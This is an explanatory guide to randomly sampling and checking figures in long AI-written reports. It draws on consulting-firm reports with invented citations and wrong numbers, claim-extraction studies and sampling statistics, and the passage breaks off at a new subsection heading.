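# Random spot checks of AI-generated figures: how to sample, trace and review more numbers than anyone can verify

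## Why checking every figure fails, and what a random sample can show

In a random spot check, reviewers judge a long document by verifying a small part of it. They list its figures, pick some at random, and compare each one with evidence from outside the document. A figure means any statement with a number in it that can be right or wrong, such as a total, a rate, a date or a comparison. Factory inspectors, financial auditors and election officials have long used this method. Ordinary reports now need it too, because AI systems can write figures much faster than people can trace them, and the wrong ones read as smoothly as the right ones.

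### Published reports with invented sources and wrong numbers

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor there. The book did not exist, and Paoli recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) that Rudge had never heard of it and that its title lay outside Crawford's field. The department learned of the errors from a journalist on 22 August. Letters the department later released list a second non-existent book under Crawford's name, an untraceable law-journal article, and a faulty summary of a federal court case. Deloitte conceded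 that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors, since staff had used it to format citations and summarise the case.

The $290,000 reported in headlines was the price of the report in US dollars. CFO Dive puts the refund at just over A$97,000, the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the chief executive of the Australian firm admitted that staff had not followed the proper review and oversight processes. Deloitte stood by its findings. The documented errors all concern citations, a quotation and the court case, and none is a wrong number.

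In October 2025 KPMG published a report on customer experience and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on its own. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking references, examined the report's 45 citations. According to the KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five point accurately to a real source, 28 garble the title or other details of a real source, and 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero has a product to sell, but others backed up its complaint about the report's content. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. KPMG took the report down in June 2026 and said it was looking into how the report came to be published.

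The evidence of wrong numbers in the KPMG report is weaker. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, citing only "KPMG research", but the firm's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, gives 71%. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, treats this as a plain contradiction. GPTZero allows that there may be an explanation, and an outsider can hardly settle the question with such a vague source. The user numbers for Doctolib, a healthcare company, seem to date from 2022 and may have been correct then.

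A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports by PwC Middle East and finds only four citations that are invented in the strict sense. But one report gave China 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles and cited the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook, which puts the number at 3.58 million. The source is real and the citation leads to it, yet PwC's figure is more than three times the agency's, perhaps because a count of cars was mistaken for a count of chargers. The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*. The Decoder quoted PwC as saying it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

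Invented citations and wrong numbers call for different checks. A library search will show that a cited book doesn't exist, but to catch the wrong figure of 13 million, a reviewer has to open the energy agency's outlook and find the line on charging points. Reviewers can catch some wrong numbers without opening a source, because the report contradicts itself. AB magazine points out that an EY Canada report, recalled in May 2026, put the world's unused loyalty points at US$60–100 billion in the summary and at more than US$200 billion a few pages later. A bad footnote doesn't prove that a number is wrong. One of PwC's survey percentages carried a link to an article that never mentions the survey, but the percentage may still be correct.

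A faulty citation needs correcting whether a person or an AI made the error, so the cause matters little to a reviewer. In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. Accenture blamed human error for the faults in one of the papers and said it had found no evidence that AI was the cause, according to Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026).

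### Ten thousand figures and three hundred checks

Suppose an AI system has written a report with 10,000 figures in its text, tables and charts, and the reviewers have time to check 300. If each check takes ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours. Checking all 10,000 would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, by which time some of the figures would be out of date.

Financial auditors face the same problem. In the US, their sampling rules are set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2315* allows sampling when the cost and time of examining everything outweigh the harm that a mistaken conclusion would do. If the harm would be greater, the auditor has to examine everything. Even that gives no certainty, because an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a problem in one.

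With only 300 checks to make, the reviewers would naturally start at the beginning or pick whatever looks odd. KPMG's reference list shows how starting at the beginning can mislead. GPTZero published a verdict on each of the 45 citations, and it counted none of the first fourteen as accurate but all three of numbers 38, 39 and 40. Entries 32 to 40 have a different format from the others, and GPTZero suspects that a better tool produced them or that a person edited them. Errors in AI-written text can easily cluster like this, since different parts come from different sources, prompts or tools. In Deloitte's report, the journalist's list places the references to Crawford's non-existent books between pages 52 and 88, so a reviewer who checked only the first fifty pages would have found none of them.

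Checking the figures that look odd is a better way to find errors than random sampling, and it is how Rudge found his. But it depends on what the reader knows, and 13 million charging points in a country as large as China will not strike most people as odd. Suppose reviewers pick the 300 strangest figures and find 40 wrong. They should correct the 40, but they cannot say that 13% of the report is wrong, because they chose those figures for looking wrong. Nor can they say that the other 9,700 are fine. If all 300 had been correct, the reviewers would have learned that their suspicions were a poor guide, but they would still know nothing about the other 9,700.

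A random sample avoids this problem. Chance decides which figures are selected, and every figure has a known, nonzero probability of selection. In the simplest version, reviewers check 300 of the 10,000 figures, and each figure has the same 3% chance of being selected. If 500 of the 10,000 are wrong, the sample will include about 15 of them, wherever they appear in the report and however plausible they look. Reviewers can therefore use the sample to estimate how many figures in the whole report are wrong.

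The PCAOB is looser. It asks for a sample that the auditor can expect to be representative, and it accepts "haphazard" selection, where the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern but also without a random method. This may work tolerably well in practice, but nobody knows how likely the auditor was to pick any given figure, so the calculations below do not apply to such a sample.

The population is the full list of figures that the check is meant to support a conclusion about. A sample supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from. If that list leaves out the numbers in the charts, the charts remain untested even if all 300 sampled figures prove correct. Similarly, auditors can't find the unpaid bills a company failed to record by sampling the ones it did record, so they have to look elsewhere, such as at payments made after the year's end.

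The tolerable error rate is the highest share of wrong figures at which the reviewers would still accept the report. They should set it before they see any results. The running example uses 2%, or 200 wrong figures out of 10,000. The PCAOB mentions tolerable rates of 5% and of 10% or more, but those are poor benchmarks for a published report because they concern lapses in a company's internal procedures, such as a missing approval on a payment. An unapproved payment may still be recorded at the right amount.

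The upper bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. If all 300 sampled figures are correct, the upper bound is just under 1%, or roughly 100 wrong figures in the report. If 100 figures were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sample with no errors is therefore strong evidence against more than about 100 errors in the report, though there may be fewer or none. With one wrong figure in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and with two it passes 2%. Reviewers who want 95% confidence that the report meets the 2% limit can therefore accept it with at most one error in the sample.

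### How a sound sample can still mislead

The PCAOB divides an auditor's uncertainty into two parts. One is sampling risk, the risk that the sample misleads because it differs from the population. By chance, the 300 sampled figures might have a lower or higher error rate than the whole report. A larger sample reduces this risk.

An unlucky sample can lead to two kinds of mistake. Incorrect acceptance means passing a report that has too many errors, and incorrect rejection means failing one that is good enough. Under the rule of at most one error in 300, a report with slightly over 200 wrong figures would pass in fewer than 2 draws out of 100. But the rule is so strict that a report with only 50 wrong figures, a quarter of what the reviewers said they would tolerate, would fail about 44 times in 100.

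For auditors, incorrect acceptance is worse than incorrect rejection because it ends the inquiry. An incorrect rejection takes up the auditor's time with extra work, but that work ordinarily leads to the right conclusion. The same holds for the report with 10,000 figures, at least where the reviewers can do a second round. If they instead discard any report that fails the check, a rule that rejects good reports nearly half the time is a bad rule, and they need a larger sample or a higher tolerable rate.

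Nonsampling risk is the risk that the conclusion is wrong for a reason other than sampling. The reviewer may fail to recognise a wrong figure, or the check may be unsuited to the error. For example, a reviewer who confirms only that the cited source exists would pass PwC's figure of 13 million charging points, even in a sample of 3,000 or a check of all 10,000 figures. The upper bound of 1% also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong figure they draw, so the true bound is higher if they miss any. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That seems optimistic for AI-written reports, given that Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and EY all published faulty ones.

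### Estimating, finding and deterring

Reviewers can want different things from their 300 checks, and the best design depends on which.

Reviewers may want to estimate the error rate, for example to compare two AI systems or to decide whether the report is worth repairing. They then need to draw a random sample, check every figure in it, and project the result onto the whole population. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who samples 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000 projects $60,000 for all 1,000. Similarly, 6 wrong figures in a sample of 300 suggest about 200 in 10,000, though the true number could be higher or lower.

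Or they may want to find at least one error if many exist. One invented source can be enough to send a report back to its author, so the reviewers can stop once they find one. For this purpose, it makes sense to check doubtful figures more often, but reviewers who do so without recording the selection probabilities can't estimate the overall error rate. If every figure is equally likely to be drawn, the chance of finding an error depends on how many there are. With 100 wrong figures in the report, 300 checks will almost certainly find one. With ten, the chance is about 26%. With only one, it is 3%, so a spot check is a poor way to look for a single wrong figure, even one that would discredit the report.

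The third aim is to deter deliberate changes. Unlike an honest error, a deliberate one is likely to be placed where nobody will check. Someone who can predict which 300 figures will be checked can alter any of the other 9,700 without being caught. The selection therefore has to stay unknown until the text is final, and no figure can be exempt. A 3% chance of discovery may not deter someone when the false figure is valuable, which is a reason to check important figures at much higher rates. Auditors who discover fraud also ordinarily have to consider wider implications than those who discover a mistake, because whoever altered one figure may have altered others.

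These methods come from older trades. Starting in the 1920s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, including Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, worked out how an inspector could accept or reject a whole batch of parts after testing a few. Financial auditors adapted sampling to accounts, where items differ greatly in value and some bookkeepers have reasons to falsify them. Election officials in several US states now compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the declared winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

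## Listing the figures and deciding what counts as an error

To draw 300 figures at random, reviewers first need a numbered list of all 10,000. They also need to agree on what counts as one figure and when a figure is wrong. Different rules can produce quite different error rates for the same report, so reviewers should write the rules down before they check anything.

### Making the list

A reviewer can make the list by hand, going through the text, tables and charts in order and numbering each figure. Each entry needs the figure's place in the report, its exact wording, and enough context for somebody else to check it. Nobody can check "14.1%" without knowing what grew, by which measure and over which period. Even at 15 seconds a figure, listing 10,000 figures takes about 42 hours, almost as long as the 300 checks.

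An AI extractor is much faster. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes one called Claimify, which uses a language model to go through a text sentence by sentence. The model removes anything that can't be verified, works out from context what ambiguous words refer to, and splits the rest into claims that make sense on their own. If it can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence. That is reasonable for automated fact-checking, but for a sampling list, reviewers should have the extractor keep ambiguous figures and mark them as unclear, since readers will still see them in the report.

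A sentence often contains several figures. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which studies the fact-checking of long AI-written research reports, verifies whole sentences and counts a sentence as wrong if any part of it is wrong. This avoids mistakes in splitting sentences up, but it changes the error rate. If a sentence contains five figures and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the sentence has about a 5% chance of being wrong. Reviewers who have set a 2% error limit for figures therefore need to list each figure separately, so "Sales rose 14.1% to $39.7 billion" makes two entries.

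A report may also repeat a figure in its summary, its text and a table. If the list includes all three copies, one mistake can count as three errors. It is simpler to list the figure once, with all its locations, and have a program compare the copies.

### Testing the extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the original text supports each extracted claim, whether the claims cover everything verifiable in the text, and whether each claim includes enough context. They test context by adding what is missing from a claim and checking whether a fact-checking system changes its verdict. The verdict changed for about 12% of the claims extracted by Claimify.

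An extractor can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors, all running on GPT-4o. The text supported 99% of VeriScore's claims, but those claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details. DnD covered 92% of the details, but the text did not support 11% of its claims. Claimify did well on both tests, with 99% of its claims supported and 88% of the details covered. Newer models would probably do better, but reviewers can't know how well an extractor handles their report until they test it.

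To measure coverage, reviewers can pick 20 pages at random, list the figures on them by hand without looking at the extractor's list, and then compare the two. Suppose they find 500 figures and the extractor found only 450 of those. The extractor's full list then probably lacks about 1,000 of the report's 10,000 figures, and a sample drawn from that list can't include them. If 300 figures drawn from the list all prove correct, the 1% upper bound on the error rate applies only to the roughly 9,000 figures on the list.

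A program can find many of the missing figures by flagging every number in the text that has no entry in the list. But simple pattern matching misreads ranges, dates and values such as "3.2M", according to *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026), which used it to score AI models that read data from charts. A search for digits will also miss figures written as words, such as "doubled" and "a third".

### Results from 1,440 investment memos

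Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, listed and checked claims on a much larger scale. They had four AI agents, based on Codex, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, write 1,440 memos of roughly 1,000 words each, one per agent for each of 30 public companies in each of 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each memo, the agent could use only the company's official documents for that quarter, such as its regulatory filing and earnings release.

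An extractor then split the memos into 77,272 claims and recorded the wording, location and type of each. A second program searched the same official documents for evidence. Before using any evidence, it compared the company, period, units, accounting basis and definition of the measure with those in the claim. It labelled each claim verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted or not applicable. "Refuted" required evidence that directly contradicted the claim.

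The program refuted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one refuted claim. With about 50 or 60 claims in a memo, even a low error rate leaves many memos with a mistake.

Luo and colleagues reviewed 200 of the refuted claims by hand and confirmed the refutation in 188 cases, so false alarms don't explain the result. They also audited 500 extracted claims. All 500 kept the memo's meaning, 96% began and ended in the right place, and 91% had the right type. But this audit covered only claims that the extractor had found, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. Their draft gives no counts for an audit of the claims labelled verified, so the number of wrong claims among them is unknown.

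At least a few of the claims labelled partially verified probably contained errors. In a Codex memo on Home Depot, the section on the latest quarter puts sales of building materials at $52.8 billion, decor at $51.8 billion and hardlines at $48.6 billion. They add up to $153.2 billion, but the company's total sales in the quarter were $39.7 billion. The three numbers evidently cover the full year. The program labelled all three claims partially verified, so they don't count towards the error rate.

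The error rate also depends on which claims are counted in the total. The program labelled 19% of Codex's claims not applicable, mostly because they were opinions or disclaimers. Luo and colleagues include these in the total. Without them, Codex's error rate rises from 1.8% to 2.2%, which would put it over the 2% limit in the running example. Reviewers should list only statements that can be right or wrong.

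### Six kinds of error

Home Depot's results can illustrate the main ways a figure goes wrong. In the quarter that ended on 2 February 2025, the company's net sales were $39.7 billion, up $4.9 billion or 14.1% from a year earlier. Comparable sales, a measure meant to leave out growth from sources such as acquisitions and new stores, rose 0.8%. The wrong statements in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
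|---|---|---|
| Wrong source value | "Net sales were $37.9 billion" | Two digits have changed places |
| Wrong unit or period | "Net sales in the quarter were $159.5 billion" | This is the full-year number |
| Wrong arithmetic | "Net sales rose by $5.9 billion" | The difference is $4.9 billion |
| Rounding | "Net sales were about $39 billion" | $39.7 billion rounds to $40 billion |
| True number, false statement | "Comparable sales rose 14.1%" | Net sales rose 14.1% |
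| Unsupported number | "Shoppers spent 34 minutes per visit" | No source gives this number |

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI models' mistakes about company filings into 13 types. That much detail is useful with thousands of answers, but a sample of 300 figures will usually contain only a few errors, so six types are enough.

A true number in a false statement is the easiest of these errors to miss, because the reviewer finds the number in the source. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on questions about Indian investment funds. One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The data had a field named "growth" with the value 84,955, and GPT-4.1 answered Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is ten million). But that field held the change in the funds'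 total assets, which also go up when share prices rise. The net inflow was Rs. 29,329 crore.

To catch this error, a reviewer has to look up what the field measures. AI checkers need that information too. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 23 of 44 such errors when Yadav and colleagues gave it only the data, and 40 when they added a definition of each field.

Unsupported numbers are hard to classify because they may be correct. Luo and colleagues don't count unverified claims as errors, which affects how the agents compare. Codex has the highest share of refuted claims, but if unverified claims also counted as errors, it would have the lowest error rate, at 7.0%, and Claude would have the highest, at 11.8%.

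For a published report, it seems right to count a number as an error if the reviewer can't find a source for it within a set time, but to record it separately from numbers that a source contradicts. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would change if all the items they couldn't check were wrong. If it would, they should consider other ways to get the evidence.

### How much rounding to allow

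Reviewers also have to decide how close a figure must be to the true value to count as correct, and this choice can change the error rate a lot. *ChartAgent* (2025) gives the accuracy of ten AI models on questions about charts at six tolerances, from 0.1% to 15%. The usual tolerance for chart questions is 5%.

A tolerance of 5% is far too loose for most reports. As Carstensen points out, it accepts anything from 19.0 to 21.0 when the true value is 20.0. No single percentage suits all figures. A tolerance of 1% would accept $39.4 billion for Home Depot's sales and the year 2005 in place of 2025. But it would reject a growth rate of 0.8% if the exact value was 0.84%, even though 0.8% is correctly rounded.

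A better rule is to round the source's value to the precision used in the report and then require an exact match. Under this rule, a source value of $39.704 billion matches a reported $39.7 billion but not $39.8 billion, and years have to match exactly.

Reviewers should recalculate calculated figures from unrounded values where they can, because rounding can make a correct figure look wrong. In the Home Depot memo, operating income is $4.5 billion, up 8.5% from $4.1 billion. The 8.5% matches the company's filing, but a reviewer who compares the two rounded numbers gets an increase of 9.8% and may mark the 8.5% as an error.

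Where they can't, they can estimate how far rounding could move the result. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) did this for a test of AI models on calculations in radiation medicine. It changed the inputs at random by up to 0.05%, recorded the largest change in each answer, and allowed for the rounding of the answer itself. For most types of calculation, this led to a tolerance of 1%. It then checked which known mistakes the tolerance would hide. Mistakes that typically changed the answer by less than the tolerance went undetected at least half the time.

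Suppose the sample of 300 contains one badly wrong figure and four that are off by one in the last digit. If reviewers require an exact match after rounding, they count five errors and the report fails. With a tolerance of 1%, they may count only one, and the report passes. Reviewers who pick the tolerance after seeing these results are in effect choosing whether the report passes. If they care less about rounding errors, they can set a separate limit for them in advance.

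A program should do the comparison, because an AI model may not apply a tolerance consistently. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026), a small AI model judged twelve other models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. Its instructions required exact numbers in the first run and allowed a 1% difference in the second. If applied consistently, the looser rule could not have lowered any score, but eleven of the twelve models scored lower under it.

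### Figures that are missing

Suppose a table should cover 400 hospitals but the AI system left out 30. Every figure in the table may be correct, so no sample of those figures will reveal the gap. To look for it, a reviewer can sample from a source that includes the missing items, just as an auditor looking for unrecorded sales can sample a company's shipping documents.

In the same way, reviewers can draw 60 hospitals at random from the official register and look for each one in the table. If all 60 are there, the upper bound on the share of hospitals missing from the table is just under 5%. They should draw from the register itself rather than the AI system's working copy, which may lack the same 30 hospitals. They also need a rule for what belongs in the report, since no report repeats everything in its sources.

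*FinLFQA* (2025), a test of AI-written answers to financial questions, scores precision (the share of an answer's numbers that are correct) and recall (the share of the expected numbers that the answer contains). A sample from the report estimates something like precision, while a sample from the sources estimates recall. These are different measures, so reviewers shouldn't add the two error rates together.

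Some omissions are visible in the report as entries such as "not disclosed" or empty table cells, and reviewers should list these too. In 132 cases, Codex wrote that a company had not disclosed a number when the official documents contained it. These cases make up a third of Codex's refuted claims, and a list limited to statements with numbers would have left them all out.

### Errors with a common cause

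AI systems often repeat the same mistake. In a test by Nusrat, Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the same correction from 19 of 20 radiotherapy beam calculations, which made the results 3.0% to 6.5% too high. In a long report, a faulty script or a misread source table can cause errors in every figure that depends on it.

Suppose 50 scripts each produced 200 of the 10,000 figures, and every figure from one script is wrong. The reviewers might pick three scripts at random and check 100 figures from each, so that they only have to learn how three scripts work. But there is only a 6% chance that the faulty script is among the three. The other 94% of the time, they will find no errors in 300 checks. If they then treat the 300 as a simple random sample, they will conclude that less than 1% of the report is wrong, when the true share is 2%.

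Checking one figure from each of the 50 scripts would find the fault. A simple random sample of 300 figures would include six from each script on average, and only about two in 1,000 such samples would miss the faulty script.

One check per script is enough here only because the faulty script gets every figure wrong. If it got half of them wrong, a single check would miss the fault half the time. Six checks per script, 300 in all, would miss it less than 2% of the time.

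Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much precision reviewers lose by checking figures in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of figures checked in each group, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly errors cluster within groups. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would give an equally precise estimate.

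If a reviewer checks 100 figures from each of three scripts and ρ is 1, the design effect is 100, so the 300 checks are equivalent to only three independent checks. Even if ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the 300 checks are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. If the reviewer checks one figure per script, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 for any value of ρ.

Errors in the investment memos clustered in this way. Codex had an error rate of 1.77% and about 63 claims per memo. If its errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63). Only 37% did, because the errors were concentrated in some memos, 25 of which had six or more. Luo and colleagues' counts imply a design effect of at least 2.5 for checking whole Codex memos, so 300 claims checked that way give at most as much information as about 120 drawn from all the memos. A ρ of about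 0.025 is enough to cause this. The other three agents' errors clustered much less. If their errors were independent, 43% to 47% of their memos would contain at least one, and 40% to 41% did.

The list needs a column for the script, source table or prompt each figure came from, so that reviewers can spread their checks across scripts. If the AI system did not record this, they can group the figures by section and table instead, though one script may have supplied figures for several tables.

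## How many figures to check

Once reviewers have a numbered list and a definition of an error, they can work out how many figures to check, which depends on their aim. Showing that few of the report's figures are wrong takes a few hundred checks, but finding one of a handful of errors can take thousands.

### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a report has N figures, d of them wrong, and reviewers check n at random. Let C(N, n) stand for the number of ways to choose n items from N, which is also the number of different samples the reviewers could draw. They miss every error only if all n figures come from the N − d correct ones, and there are C(N − d, n) such samples. Every sample is equally likely, so

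chance of missing every error = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Drawing the figures one at a time gives the same result. If 100 of 10,000 figures are wrong, the first figure drawn is correct with probability 9,900/10,000. If that one is correct, the second is correct with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on down to 9,601/9,701 for the 300th. The product of these fractions, 4.7%, is the chance that all 300 are correct, so 300 checks find at least one error about 95% of the time.

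All 300 fractions are close to 0.99, so it makes little difference if reviewers use the first one throughout:

chance of missing every error ≈ (1 − d/N)^n

Here that gives 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses this version to plan its sampling, as its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) explains. This version slightly overstates the chance of missing the errors because it assumes reviewers could draw the same figure twice.

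There is another approximation, which starts from the wrong figures. Reviewers who check 300 of 10,000 figures leave 97% unchecked, so each wrong figure has a 97% chance of escaping. The chance that all d escape is about

(1 − n/N)^d

If the report has one wrong figure, the reviewers have a 97% chance of missing it and a 3% chance of finding it. If it has ten, the chance of missing them all is 0.97^10, or 74%, so the reviewers find at least one 26% of the time. The report would have to contain 23 wrong figures for them to have an even chance of finding any.

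Both approximations work because the number of figures checked and the number of wrong figures are interchangeable in the exact formula (Aslam, Popa and Rivest, 2007, *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*). For a given total number of figures, 300 random checks are as likely to miss all of 100 errors as 100 checks are to miss all of 300.

### The rule of three

If the sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

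(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 checks find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 97 wrong figures in 10,000, because if there were 98 or more, fewer than 5% of 300-figure samples would be clean.

Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a rate above 5%, but a rate just below that would still be worrying.

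Aslam and colleagues offer an intuitive version, which is to check enough figures to expect three wrong ones. You will then find at least one about 95% of the time.

For 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a collection match a description. When its sample contains no match, the system uses the 90% version to return an upper limit, so users see "fewer than" some number instead of zero. Reviewers should report a clean sample the same way. After 300 clean checks, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the figures are wrong, but not that the error rate is 0%.

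### Sample sizes for 10,000 figures

The table shows how many of 10,000 figures reviewers have to check to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit. The numbers for samples with no errors come from *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the International Plant Protection Convention's standard for inspecting plant shipments. The same calculation gives the numbers for samples with one or two errors.

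| Limit | Wrong figures at the limit | Checks needed, no errors found | Checks needed, one error found | Checks needed, two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 200 | 148 | 234 | 310 |
| 1% | 100 | 294 | 464 | 615 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 581 | 913 | 1,205 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,588 | 3,941 | 5,068 |

With the running example's limit of 2%, 148 checks would be enough if the reviewers were sure they would find no errors. But a report that easily meets the limit may well have an error or two in the sample, so it makes sense to allow for some.

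If reviewers allow at most one error in 300 checks, they will fail a report with only 50 wrong figures about 44% of the time. This rule is stricter than it needs to be, because with one error allowed, 234 checks are enough to keep the risk of passing a report at the 2% limit to 5%. With 310 checks, reviewers can allow two errors at the same 5% risk, and they will fail the report with 50 wrong figures only about 20% of the time.

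Reviewers have to choose the rule before they start. If they plan 300 checks, find two errors, and then add ten more checks, they give a bad report a second chance to pass, and the table no longer applies. They can plan in advance to stop early or extend the sample, but this takes a different calculation. Under the IPPC's standard, it is unacceptable to repeat a properly conducted sample in the hope of a different result. The table also applies only if reviewers recognise every wrong figure they check. If they miss some, they need larger samples.

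Higher confidence requires more checks. If a random sample from 10,000 figures contains no errors, reviewers can be 80% confident that fewer than 1% of the figures are wrong after 159 checks, 95% confident after 294 and 99% confident after 448.

For reports of other lengths, Aslam and colleagues give a formula that works on a pocket calculator. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of d wrong figures, check

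n = (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

and round up. For 100 wrong figures in 10,000, this gives 293.7, so 294 checks, the same as in the table. Aslam and colleagues prove that the formula never gives too small a sample. In their tests with up to 10,000 items, the result was never more than one check too large.

### Does a longer report need more checks?

How many figures to check depends on whether the reviewers care about the share of figures that are wrong or the total number of wrong figures. This table shows the chance that 300 checks find at least one error in reports of different lengths.

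| Figures in the report | Share checked | If 1% of the figures are wrong | If ten figures are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 97% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 95% | 3% |

If 1% of the figures are wrong, each random draw has about a 1% chance of finding an error, whether the report has 10,000 figures or 100,000. The length of the report therefore hardly affects how many figures to check. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains. You can judge how common the black grains are from a handful, whether it comes from a bucket or a beach.

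A report's length noticeably affects how many figures to check only when the report is short, because the sample then makes up a large part of the list. The auditing textbook chapter *Planning* gives an example with 1,000 items and an error limit of 3%, where 94 checks that find no errors are enough for 95% confidence. An unlimited population would need 99.

When ten figures in a report are wrong, the chance of finding at least one depends on the share of figures that reviewers check, however long the report is. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten errors in 10,000 figures, they have to check 2,588, or about a quarter. If there is only one error, they have to check 9,500 for the same chance of finding it.

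300 checks may be enough for someone who uses the report to calculate averages over thousands of figures, because they can tolerate a low error rate. A hospital that takes drug doses from the report should check every dose, because one wrong dose could kill a patient.

### What it means when a report passes

"95% confidence" means that a report with an error rate at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that a report that passes is good, but that probability also depends on how likely the report was to be good before the check.

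Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the predictive value of a pass (PVP). They consider a report that is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with a certain number of them. Reviewers check a random sample of the claims, and the report passes if all the sampled claims are correct. In one of their examples, a report has 40 claims and the reviewers check five. If two claims are false, the report passes only if both are among the 35 unchecked claims, which has a probability of (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%.

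Suppose reviewers check 100 reports of this kind, half of them reliable. All 50 reliable reports pass, and so do about 38 of the 50 unreliable ones. Of the 88 reports that pass, 50 are reliable, so passing the check raises the probability that a report is reliable only from 50% to 57%.

In general, if r is the probability that a report is reliable before the check, called the prior, and q is the probability that an unreliable report passes, then

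PVP = r / (r + (1 − r) × q)

In this example, the PVP is 92% with a prior of 90% and 25% with a prior of 20%, so the reviewers have learned very little from five checks in either case.

The 300 checks in the running example can be much more informative. If an unreliable report has 100 wrong figures in 10,000, the checks find no errors and the report passes 4.7% of the time. A pass then raises a 50% prior probability that the report is reliable to 96%, and a 10% prior to 70%. But if an unreliable report has only ten wrong figures, it passes 74% of the time, and a pass raises a 50% prior to just 58%.

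How high the PVP needs to be depends on the gain V from accepting a reliable report and the loss L from accepting an unreliable one. Bańka and Chudziak show that reviewers should accept a report when the PVP is at least L/(V + L), which is 90% if the loss is nine times the gain. In the running example with a prior of 50%, a clean sample is enough to accept the report if the alternative to a reliable report is one with 100 errors, but not if it is one with ten.

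#### Where the prior comes from

Reviewers can base the prior on earlier reports from the same AI system. If "reliable" means having no refuted claims, 60% might be a reasonable prior for a memo similar to the investment memos that Luo and colleagues studied, because about 60% of those had none. But a report with 10,000 figures is about 180 times as long as one of those memos, so it almost certainly contains an error.

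For long reports, it is more useful to call a report reliable if its error rate is low enough. Good reports will then sometimes fail the check, so the formula must include the probability that they pass. Suppose good reports have 50 wrong figures and bad ones have 200, and reviewers accept a report if they find at most one error in 300 checks. Good reports pass about 55% of the time and bad ones 1.6%. Of the reports that pass, 97% are good if half of all reports are good, and 80% are good if only one in ten is.

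Reviewers who know nothing about the AI system might want to use a neutral prior, but there are several, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can give conflicting advice when a sample contains no errors. For example, after 300 clean checks, the expected error rate is 0.33% under a common prior that treats all error rates as equally likely, but 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior, which is also common. Even a rough record of the system's past errors is probably a better guide than either.

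#### Adding true claims around false ones

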